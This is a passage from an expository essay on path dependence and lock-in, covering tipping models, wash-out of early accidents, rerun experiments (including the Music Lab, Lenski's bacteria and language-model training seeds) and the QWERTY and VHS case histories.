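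To illustrate rate-induced tipping, suppose that r is 1, h is zero and the whole landscape slides to the right without changing shape. A ball in the right-hand valley follows but lags slightly, so it sits a little way up the valley's left slope. If the landscape moves at a speed of 0.3, the ball keeps up. At any speed above 0.385, it falls steadily further behind until the hill passes underneath and the ball drops into the left-hand valley. The threshold is the same as before because, relative to the moving landscape, the motion acts like a tilt.

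Ashwin and colleagues produced all three kinds of tipping in a simple model of a planet's temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight and so keeps the planet cold. They produced the first kind by gradually dimming the sunlight and the second by adding random disturbances. For the third, they changed how reflection depends on temperature, using the same initial and final settings each time but varying the speed of the change. The temperature recovered when the parameter controlling that speed was 0.18 per year, but underwent a runaway change when it was 0.19.

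Some kinds of tipping give more warning than others. A valley becomes shallower before it vanishes, so the ball recovers more slowly from each kick, and climate researchers have looked for signs of this slowing in past records. There is no such sign when kicks push the ball out of a valley that hasn't changed, and Ashwin and colleagues describe this noise-induced tipping as "intrinsically unpredictable".

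They also differ in how much an accident can change. The kicks can determine where the ball ends up only while there are at least two valleys. Once h has passed 0.385, only one valley is left, and the kicks can affect only when the ball gets there.

### How long the ball stays

Kicks will eventually carry the ball over any hill of fixed height. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the average time this takes, which chemists first used for the rates of reactions. When the noise is weak compared with the height of the hill, the average time to get from one valley to the other is approximately

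T = (2π / √(ab)) × e^(H/D)

where a and b are the curvatures of the landscape at the bottom of the valley and the top of the hill, H is the height of the hill above the valley, and D is the strength of the noise. With r = 1 and h = 0, a is 2, b is 1 and H is 1/4. If D is 0.05, the average stay is 4.44 × e⁵, or about 660 units of time. Halving D to 0.025 makes it 4.44 × e¹⁰, or about 98,000. Halving D again makes it about 2 billion.

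*Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the formula to kicks from a fast chaotic process, which may be fully deterministic.

Berglund also reports that, when the noise is weak, the time spent in a valley is memoryless. As long as the landscape stays fixed, a ball that has been in a valley for 10,000 units of time is as likely to leave in the next unit as one that has just settled there.

If one valley is deeper, the ball will eventually spend most of its time there, even if it started in the other. For example, when h is 0.1 and D is 0.025, the average stay is about 2,700 units of time in the shallower valley and about 6.8 million in the deeper one. An accident at the start could keep the ball in the shallower valley for a few thousand units, but over the long run it spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time in the deeper one.

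Game theorists have found something similar in models of social conventions, where people usually do what suits them given what others do, but occasionally deviate at random. In these models, a large group can take extremely long to switch conventions. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of deviating in any round, and the convention changes only if at least 40 per cent deviate at once. This happens about once in a thousand rounds in a group of 10, but less than once in 10²⁵ rounds in a group of 100.

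Sandholm surveyed models that predict history makes no difference in the long run, and judged only those with local interaction to be credible. In those models, people deal mainly with a few neighbours, so a small group can switch first and the change can then spread.

Intermediate steps also speed up change, as *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (2000) found for conventions. With D at 0.05, a single hill of height 0.5 multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000. If there are instead two hills of height 0.25, with a valley between them as low as the first, the waiting time at each hill is multiplied by only about 150. A machine that works with both an old standard and a new one may provide such a step.

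### How the effect of the start washes out

Suppose a society uses one of two systems, A or B, and has a 1 per cent chance of switching each century. After one century, its chance of using A is 99 per cent if it started with A and 1 per cent if it started with B. The gap of 98 percentage points measures how much the starting system still matters, and each further century multiplies the gap by 0.98.

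After 100 centuries, the chance of using A is about 57 per cent after one start and 43 per cent after the other, a gap of about 13 percentage points. After 1,000 centuries, the gap is about two parts in a billion. This fading is called wash-out. In this example, the effect of the start takes about 3,400 years to halve, so an accident could shape most of recorded history and still make almost no difference to the distant future.

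*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* argues that, because probabilities compound, expected effects more than a billion years away should have no influence on our decisions. Longtermism holds that they should have a substantial influence. In the two-system example, even a one-in-a-million risk of switching per century would leave a gap of only about two parts in a billion after a billion years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has examined strategies that aim to put the world into a lasting state, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that work calls persistent-difference strategies. Whether they can work over such long periods depends on how the risk of reversal changes over time.

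### What permanence requires

If the risk of reversal stays constant, however small, reversal is certain to happen eventually. A state has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future periods is finite. This follows from a formula that *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) gives for lifespans, in which the probability of surviving to a given age is e raised to the power of minus the cumulative risk up to that age. If the cumulative risk grows without limit, the probability of survival falls to zero.

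| Risk of reversal in successive periods | Chance of lasting 10 periods | Chance of lasting 1,000 periods | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | 35% | practically zero | zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the period) | 74% | 47% | zero |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk keeps falling and the state has about a 23 per cent chance of lasting a million periods, yet it is certain to end eventually. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) describes a similar pattern for technologies, called Lindy's law, in which a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its current age. If its expected remaining life equals its age, its yearly risk of ending is 2 divided by its age in years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* discusses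 a related rule in which the risk is 1 divided by the age. Under both rules, old technologies are less likely to end in a given year than new ones, but all of them end eventually.

In the landscape, the risk can fall because the hill grows. Berglund and Gentz found that if r keeps rising after the fork at least in proportion to time, the chance that the ball ever crosses back is exponentially small when the noise is weak. Even much slower growth can be enough to keep the sum of the risk over time finite. If the height of the hill is D times the natural logarithm of time, the risk falls roughly as 1 divided by time, and its sum is infinite. At twice that height, the risk falls roughly as 1 divided by time squared, which makes the sum finite.

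Valleys can deepen in this way as people build around a technology. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh (2023), in *Path dependence in an evolving system*, call this path-furrowing and give car engines as an example. If 90 per cent of drivers switched to electric cars in one day, the chargers would still be missing, and many drivers would want to switch back. If subsidies kept some drivers in electric cars long enough, firms would have a reason to build chargers, and switching back would become steadily less likely.

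The risk also falls if the kicks fade, which computer scientists have studied in simulated annealing. In this method, a program searches for the lowest valley by shaking the ball and gradually reducing the shaking. *Mathematical aspects of the Digital Annealer's simulated annealing algorithm* (2023) proves that, if the shaking in one version falls as a constant divided by the logarithm of time, the program reliably finds the lowest valley if and only if that constant is at least the depth of the deepest other valley. *Piecewise deterministic simulated annealing* (2014) shows that, in a related method, if the shaking fades too fast, the ball has some chance of getting stuck for ever each time it visits a valley.

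Similar results hold for conventions. Pak (2008) found that if random deviations die out slowly enough, a broad class of models still has a single long-run distribution. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, found that the conditions for this become more restrictive as the population grows. In theory, then, a chance event could plausibly have permanent effects in a large society where people gradually stop experimenting. The philosopher William MacAskill calls a similar idea "lock-in escape velocity".

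### Degrees of irreversibility

People call very different situations irreversible, including some that are only expensive to reverse. For example, a railway can change its gauge, the distance between its rails, whenever someone is willing to pay, because engineers know how to move rails and replace wheels. Japan's power grid, which is split between two frequencies, is similar.

A metastable state lasts a long time but ends if a large enough shock occurs. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh describe the QWERTY keyboard in roughly these terms. Neither a single typist nor the few people who use other layouts can displace it, but if more than half the population switched to the same alternative at about the same time, that layout would probably persist instead.

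An absorbing state is one that a process never leaves. Arthur's model reaches one when one technology leads by 21 adopters, but only because adopters then never have a reason to choose the other. Real examples are harder to find, but extinction can be one. If a pesticide kills the last members of a species and nobody has kept any of their cells or DNA, the species cannot be brought back.

An absorbing state can also erase the effects of an accident. Suppose an accident decides which of two pesticides farmers use, and both carry the same constant yearly risk of wiping out an insect species. The species eventually dies out in both histories, perhaps at different dates. The accident permanently affects the species' survival only if the species is more likely to avoid extinction forever in one history than in the other.

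### Landscapes and societies

These calculations need the height of the hill and the strength of the kicks, and nobody has measured either for a society. Rough guesses are not good enough, because the length of a stay depends exponentially on their ratio. With D at 0.025, a 20 per cent error in the hill's height would change the estimate of 98,000 units of time to about 13,000 or 720,000. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh base their whole account on landscapes of this kind, but they accept that nobody can calculate an exact probability of switching for a real system.

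A long record without a reversal is weak evidence that a change is permanent. Japan's two mains frequencies have coexisted for about 130 years. If the yearly chance of unification had been constant, that record would rule out values above about 2.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But at 2.3 per cent a year, a split would last only 43 years on average, so the record is consistent with both that average and a split that never ends. The evidence is weaker still if we chose Japan because its split had lasted.

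A single landscape is itself a simplification. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh note that a landscape with a definite height at every point rarely exists when several things change at once, as they usually do. The landscape's shape can also depend on the path people have taken, so a valley they never entered might have looked quite different if they had entered it. And the valleys may vanish for unrelated reasons. If people stopped typing, for example, the contest between keyboard layouts would end without anyone switching.

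The biggest difference is that people, unlike a ball, can deliberately reshape the landscape. A government, for example, can order everyone to change keyboards on the same day. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh treat such organised action separately, as path-breaking, because it is much harder to predict than ordinary habits. A lock-in that looks nearly permanent in a model of typists alone can therefore look much less secure once the model includes legislators.

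## Experiments that run the same history many times

Researchers can rerun small histories, though not one as large as the electrification of Japan. They start several copies of a market, a bacterial population or a computer program from the same state, keep the copies separate and compare how they turn out. The more the copies differ at the end, the greater the effect of accidents along the way.

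### Eight copies of a music market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that ran the same market for pop songs eight times. On a website called the Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most came from a site popular with American teenagers. One visitor in five, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest each went into one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and received about 700 people.

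The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts were easy to ignore. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that visitors who could see the counts had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song when the songs were in the grid, and almost a 50 per cent chance when they were in the ranked column.

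Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. The averages below come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

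| | Inequality, counts hidden | Inequality, counts visible | Unpredictability, counts hidden | Unpredictability, counts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Column ranked by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average market share is 2.1 per cent, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. Visible counts clearly raised both measures in both experiments. Unpredictability rose further from the grid to the column, but that increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

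The hidden-count condition had only one group, so the researchers split it at random into halves and compared them. The halves differed by 0.4 or 0.5 points, about what sampling alone would produce with roughly a thousand downloads in each half. More downloads should therefore shrink the difference. Krumme and colleagues fitted a version of Pólya's urn to the ranked-column experiment and ran it for 100,000 listens, 40 times as many as in one of the experiment's worlds. The difference fell to 0.005 points with hidden counts but was still about 0.8 points with visible counts, so in the model, early luck did not average out when listeners could see the counts.

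Quality limited the effect of chance. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who could not see download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Success averaged over all eight worlds was quite predictable, with a correlation of 0.93 between a song's average rank in the first experiment and in the second. A record company would have a fair idea of a song's average sales if it could release the song in eight separate worlds, but it can release it in only one.

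Krumme and colleagues also found that popularity strongly affected which songs people tried, but had no detectable effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it. A good song could therefore fail by chance because few people heard it. A third experiment fits this explanation. Its 2,930 participants were older and listened to about twice as many songs each, and success was more predictable than in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that appealing songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

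The third experiment also showed how much a song's perceived quality depends on who is listening. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment. With the third experiment's older audience, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

### Starting with false popularity

Small early leads grew in the Music Lab, and *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) tested whether a large false lead would last. The researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular, and then let 12,207 people use the site. For most songs the false popularity gradually became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

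Whether a random early vote has a lasting effect can depend on its direction. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 comments on a website a first up-vote, a first down-vote, or no vote. Comments that began with an up-vote attracted more up-votes. Those that began with a down-vote attracted more down-votes, but other users gave them enough extra up-votes to cancel the effect. An experiment that tested only one kind of vote would have given a misleading answer about whether such accidents last.

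### The platform that never won

Around the same time, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran an experiment that seemed to show the opposite. It tested whether people could get stuck on an inferior platform, as typists are often said to be stuck with QWERTY. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that 80 people took part, in groups of four. For the first five of 15 rounds, each group had only one platform, usually the inferior one. Then a second platform appeared, and everyone could choose between the two in each round.

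In 60 runs, Hossain and Morgan's groups never got stuck on the inferior platform. "Somehow, the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem," they wrote in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* When the superior platform arrived second and cost more to join, it reached 90 per cent of the market in four rounds and stayed there.

In *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), each group had two people of each of two types, comparable to buyers and sellers. Everyone did better with more of the other type on their platform and fewer of their own. In one version, after fees, each person earned 9 points a round if all four were on the superior platform and 7 if all four were on the inferior one. Moving from the inferior platform to the superior one was hard because anyone who switched alone dropped from 7 points to 1.

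The payoffs also show why groups escaped. Suppose one buyer leaves for the superior platform. A seller who stays behind now earns 2 points, while a seller who follows alone earns 7, so one person's move is enough to make it worthwhile for others to follow. The buyer who went first loses 6 points in that round but gains 2 in every later round once everyone has moved. Three such rounds make up the loss, and the groups had ten rounds of free choice.

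### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Hossain and Morgan tested whether a group would stay on the worse of two platforms. Salganik and colleagues measured how much the market shares of 48 songs varied between worlds, and in their experiment too, the best songs rarely failed.

The two experiments also differed in ways that should affect how much early luck matters. Hossain and Morgan's subjects had a table of payoffs, so they knew which platform was better, whereas people in the Music Lab had to listen to a song to find out whether they liked it. One person switching platforms can lead the rest of a group of four to follow, but one download hardly changes the ranking in a Music Lab world of 700 people. Hossain and Morgan's subjects also chose again every round and could switch without penalty.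 Each person in the Music Lab took part only once, as in Arthur's model, where lock-in happens partly because people keep what they first choose.

Neither experiment closely resembles how people adopt real technologies. Buyers can often find out which product is better, as in the platform game, but there are many of them and switching may be expensive. Other experiments suggest that such obstacles matter. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey had pairs of players who could not communicate search for compatible platforms. When the results of their choices were certain, players who learned that their platforms were incompatible switched less often if switching cost more. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) made moves irreversible and found that players were more reluctant to go first than the theory predicted.

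Hossain and Morgan's result is also fragile. Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with students in Norway and got almost the same outcome. They then changed one payoff, so that someone on the inferior platform earned 19 points instead of 8 when both people of the other type were there and the rival of their own type was not. The inferior platform was still worse for the group as a whole, and the change did not alter anyone's best reply to the others' choices. Yet when the inferior platform had the head start, the superior platform's share averaged below 30 per cent over the last ten rounds.

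Players seem to have repeated choices that had recently earned many points, including the occasional windfall of 19. Heggedal and Helland point out that this was not lock-in, since the groups never settled. In the final set of rounds, 27 per cent of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs. A head start for the inferior platform did lower a player's chance of choosing the superior one, by about 11 percentage points.

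Not every market settles on one platform. *Do traders learn to select efficient market institutions?* reports that, under constant returns to scale, two trading platforms both stayed in use because sellers could charge more on the less efficient one.

### When an inferior option keeps its lead

Other experiments have produced lock-in, which *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines as the intrinsically less appealing option ending up with the majority. The paper offers a simple rule for when this happens. It reanalyses three experiments in which people in several separate worlds chose one after another between two options, knowing something about earlier choices.

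The rule compares two numbers. The first is the difference in appeal, which is how much more often people choose the better option when both are equally popular. If they split 55 to 45, the difference is 10 percentage points. The second is the marginal majority effect, which is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead.

Suppose that jump is 20 points and the difference in appeal is 10. The worse option then has about a 35 per cent chance of being chosen when it is just behind and 55 per cent when it is just ahead. If early luck gives it 51 per cent of the choices, the next person has a 55 per cent chance of choosing it, so its lead tends to last. Gelastopoulos and colleagues use the urn theorem of Hill and colleagues to prove that lock-in is always possible when the jump is larger than the difference in appeal. In this example, the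 probability of lock-in is at least 13 per cent.

The three experiments gave very different results:

- In one, people chose between pairs of artworks, songs and similar items. The less appealing option never kept a majority in any of seven questions, even when the researchers gave it a false head start of about 110 choices to 10.
- In another, American Democrats and Republicans gave their views on 20 statements after learning which party had supported each one more so far. In 19 cases, the party less inclined to support a statement ended up supporting it more in at least one world.
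- In the third, people answered 30 questions about art, geometry and visual puzzles, and lock-in occurred for some questions but not others.

Across all three, lock-in occurred at least once for 28 of the 29 questions where the jump exceeded the difference in appeal, and for only 5 of the 26 where it did not. It occurred in 103 of 280 individual runs for the first group of questions and 8 of 249 for the second. The main analysis used the same data to estimate the jumps and to test the rule, which makes the rule appear to fit better than it does. Some runs also had only 100 people, so a few of these majorities might not have lasted.

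The rule also loosely explains the platform experiment. Hossain and Morgan's subjects could see exactly how much better one platform was, so they had less reason to follow a narrow majority. In the trivia experiment, the majority influenced people most on geometry questions, where many presumably did not know the answer.

This kind of lock-in is milder than the kind in Arthur's model, where the winner eventually takes every new customer. Here an inferior option can hold 55 per cent of the market indefinitely, so someone who looks for lock-in only where one product has driven out all others would miss it.

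### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest-running of these experiments uses bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain and put them in identical flasks. Every day, researchers move a small part of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. They also regularly freeze samples, which can be revived later. *Distinguishing among evolutionary and ecological processes shaping microbiome dynamics* compares such samples to a fossil record whose fossils can still compete with their descendants.

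All 12 populations came to grow faster than their ancestor, with large gains early on and smaller ones later. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, a study published in March 2026, describes this slowing improvement as reproducible across long evolution experiments, although the exact mutations and their order are usually unpredictable. Over 60,000 generations, Lenski's populations often changed in the same genes. But only six evolved an unusually high mutation rate, and separate lineages came to coexist in nine. How similar the populations look therefore depends on whether one compares their growth, their genes or their individual mutations.

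The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, the bacteria in one flask began to eat it. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no other population had done the same after another 20 years.

The change might have needed a single extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that happened to occur in that flask and made the final step much easier. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 with a version of Gould's replay of the tape. They revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. If only a rare mutation was needed, bacteria from every period should have been about equally likely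 to produce citrate eaters.

Trillions of cells from the original ancestor and the first 15,000 generations produced no mutants that could use citrate, while later bacteria produced them significantly more often. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one mutation that made this ability more likely to evolve had arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone observed the ability. A historian who looked for the cause only in the years just before the change would have missed that mutation.

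Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde are among the critics of this interpretation. In earlier work with colleagues, they had selected more directly for citrate use and obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in as few as 12 to 100 generations. That is good evidence that the ability can evolve without the particular history of one flask. But it doesn't undermine the replays, which compared older and younger bacteria under the same conditions. The environment seems to mostly determine whether *E. coli* can evolve to eat citrate, but earlier mutations greatly affected whether it did so in Lenski's flasks within 35 years.

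*Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, published in December 2025, explains that an early beneficial mutation may put a better evolutionary route out of reach. The logic is similar in a market whose first buyers choose whatever suits them best at the time. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review from October 2026, discusses how biologists can now recreate the paths that evolution took and build ones that it could have taken, instead of waiting for such alternatives to appear by chance.

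### The same language model, trained again

Computer scientists can rerun the training of a language model, a program that learns to predict text, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, mainly the model's initial settings and the order in which it receives the text.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 such runs, ten for each of five sizes of model. The smallest had 14 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the largest had 410 million. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for nearly all runs of the same size, and abilities emerged at about the same point in training. The exceptions were two of the ten runs of the largest model, which had sudden spikes in their error during training and finished with unusual scores.

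Individual answers varied much more between runs than average scores did. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, this means two runs gave the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five training runs of each model size gave to the next word. At first all the runs treated every word as about equally likely. They then became very similar as they learned how common each word is, and diverged sharply when they began to use context. Their predictions kept improving throughout, even while the runs were diverging.

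Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had been at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that runs agreed most on common words and grammatical ones such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. One plausible reason is that every run trains on so many examples of "the" that its starting point matters little, while it has far fewer examples of a rare word to learn from.

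More recent results show the same mixture. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 but differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale internal structure in four models, with smaller, unexplained differences. Some effects of the seed may survive even when performance is the same. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), which studies image classifiers, cites work showing that language models can keep identifiable traces of their training seed.

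However, a random seed is a very limited kind of accident. All the runs have the same design and learn from the same text, which tends to make their results similar. The experiments provide little evidence about what would have happened if researchers had chosen a different design or never collected the text. The models that van der Wal and colleagues and Fehlauer and colleagues studied were also tiny by current standards. If the trend with size continues, the seed should matter less in large models, but the two unstable runs are a reason not to assume this.

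### How far a rerun can reach

Reruns can measure how much chance matters in a system that researchers fully control, which a single history can't do. Their precision depends on the number of copies. One citrate-eating population out of 12 is consistent with any underlying probability from about 0.2 to 38 per cent. If the 60 platform runs were independent, seeing no failures would rule out a failure rate above about 5 per cent. But the same 80 people played all of them, so the true upper limit is higher.

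Applying a probability measured in one setting to another is also risky. In the Music Lab, ranking the list instead of ordering it randomly raised inequality from 0.35 to 0.51, and in the platform game, changing one payoff made coordination fail. Both changes were small compared with the difference between a website and an industry. Salganik and Watts regard the balance between appeal and chance in real cultural markets as an open question.

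The two main Music Lab experiments were also short, lasting 69 and 83 days. Over decades, people have many chances to notice that they are on a poor path and decide to leave it. Lenski's bacteria have had tens of thousands of generations, but they cannot make such a decision. Competitors also respond to one another, which could strengthen an early lead or reverse it, but a losing band in the Music Lab could not buy advertising, rewrite its song or copy a hit from another world.

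Researchers also have to keep the copies apart, whereas real countries and companies watch each other. Watching each other sometimes helps to correct an accident, because people can see a better alternative working elsewhere, but it can also spread the accident if everybody copies the same early leader. The experiments have no government that can impose a common standard, as the Japanese government considered doing with the country's power grid.

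## Case histories of technologies said to have won by accident

Real industries lack the artificial limits of these experiments, but each has only one history, so anyone who says that an accident decided the outcome has to argue about what would have happened without it. Of these cases, economists have debated the typewriter keyboard the longest.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. By David's count, he was the fifty-second person to invent one. His machine's typebars swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the print. If a bar stuck, every further keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce jams and arrived at a layout close to QWERTY. In 1873 the arms manufacturer Remington took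 over production.

QWERTY typewriters sold slowly at first, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. In the boom that followed, other firms sold typewriters with no typebars to jam. Two successful ones, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which are enough to write more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

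David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's layout. Touch typing created three conditions that together can lock a technology in. First, typists and typewriters became interdependent, since a machine was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout. Second, there were economies of scale, since the cost of using QWERTY fell as more people used it. Third, the investment was hard to reverse, because typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists.

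The accident in this account is that touch typing developed around one company's keyboard. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, points out that Remington's engineers had sensible reasons for what they did but never imagined touch-typing manuals.

### Was there a better keyboard?

David also wrote that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had designed in the 1930s. In those experiments, he wrote, the gain from switching to the new layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported gain in output at about 74 per cent.

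Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's rival keyboard. In a text reposted on Yarchive, they object that a Navy study comparing the two measured the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but averaged the QWERTY group's over the first four and last four days. If typists improve during those days, averaging makes their progress look smaller. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Dvorak, by then a naval officer, ran the study and wrote it up.

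Earl Strong, who ran a government trial of 20 typists in 1956, found the Dvorak group less accurate and advised against switching. Dvorak's supporters dispute this too. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, they accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

Dvorak's remaining advantage seems to be small. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in a survey of the debate, reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent, while the ergonomist Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours and someone types for two hours a day. If Dvorak is 5 per cent faster, the typist needs more than four years of working days to recover those hours. If it were 40 per cent faster, the top of the range in an Apple advertisement that David quoted, the typist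 would need less than nine months.

Liebowitz and Margolis therefore have a good case that few people should switch now. But their finding is not evidence against QWERTY having won by accident in the 1890s. If anything, it makes an accident more plausible, because in Arthur's model chance matters most when the contenders are closely matched. The Dvorak keyboard also did not exist in the 1890s, so comparing it with QWERTY does little to explain why QWERTY beat the Ideal keyboard.

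The case that QWERTY won by accident largely depends on how much training early typists got from manufacturers and how much from independent schools, which is still unclear. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists using other layouts won some of the early speed contests, and they argued that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so when touch typing was new, whereas David showed that independent schools were teaching QWERTY.

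### A good design for a machine that disappeared

Galbraith and Kay object, on different grounds, that QWERTY was too well designed to count as an accident. Neighbouring typebars tended to jam when a typist used them in quick succession. Sholes had 26 letters and only 44 typebars, so some letters had to be neighbours, and he chose ones that rarely occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars occur together 146 times with QWERTY. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine, they would do so 2,358 times, or about once every 61 words.

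This is good evidence that the layout suited Sholes's machine. Galbraith and Kay also argue that Sholes and his partner James Densmore kept the principle secret. Their evidence for that is weaker, since it relies heavily on how little the partners wrote about keyboard design in the roughly 600 surviving documents.

Even a brilliant design can be arbitrary for later users if the reason for it no longer applies. Typewriters that let typists see what they were typing went on sale in the mid-1890s without Sholes's arrangement of typebars, but the QWERTY layout stayed. Galbraith and Kay attribute this partly to how often QWERTY makes typists alternate hands, which increases speed, and they note that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software. But software does not remove the effort of relearning, so QWERTY's survival on computers does not show that people would choose it if they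 were starting fresh.

Some details of the QWERTY layout were probably a matter of chance. Galbraith and Kay found that Sholes could have made other swaps, such as V for J, without causing many more jams. None of the ten such swaps they tested beat QWERTY at alternating hands, but others may have been just as good.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of this dispute is about whether accidents do harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees according to the harm involved, and used the contest between the VHS and Betamax video cassette formats as an illustration.

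| Degree | What it claims | What it would mean for VHS |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any other | The formats were equally good and VHS happened to win |
| Second | The result turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known that at the time | Betamax proved to be better only after VHS had won |
| Third | The result is worse, and people could have avoided it with what they knew, or could still gain by correcting it | Most buyers preferred Betamax from the start, but none of them knew that the others did too |

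Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two degrees of path dependence are common. They thought only the third would be a serious problem for standard economics, and they knew of no convincing example of it.

David replied that almost no case can meet the definition of the third degree. If everybody would be better off after paying all the costs of a switch, sensible people would already have switched. The cost of switching may itself be a loss that a different early choice would have prevented. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), Liebowitz and Margolis complain that David and others now say their theories need no empirical support, yet still claim that the theories matter for policy.

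The degrees matter less to the question of contingency than this exchange suggests, because an early choice has lasting effects in all three. Someone who shows that a case belongs in the first degree has shown that the accident was harmless, but the outcome may still have depended on it.

An inefficient technology can also persist without any accident. Britain's railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries owned many of the wagons, the law protected their rights, and a railway saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal mines and the railways. This may be the best candidate for third-degree path dependence,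 although nobody has worked out whether the legal changes would have been worth their cost. It was not an accident, because the wagons and the rules had both made sense in the nineteenth century.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour of recording. For VHS, JVC and its parent company, Matsushita, chose a larger cassette that held two hours, enough for a film. The two systems otherwise used very similar technology. When the American company RCA wanted a recorder that could tape a whole football game, Matsushita had a four-hour machine working within six weeks.

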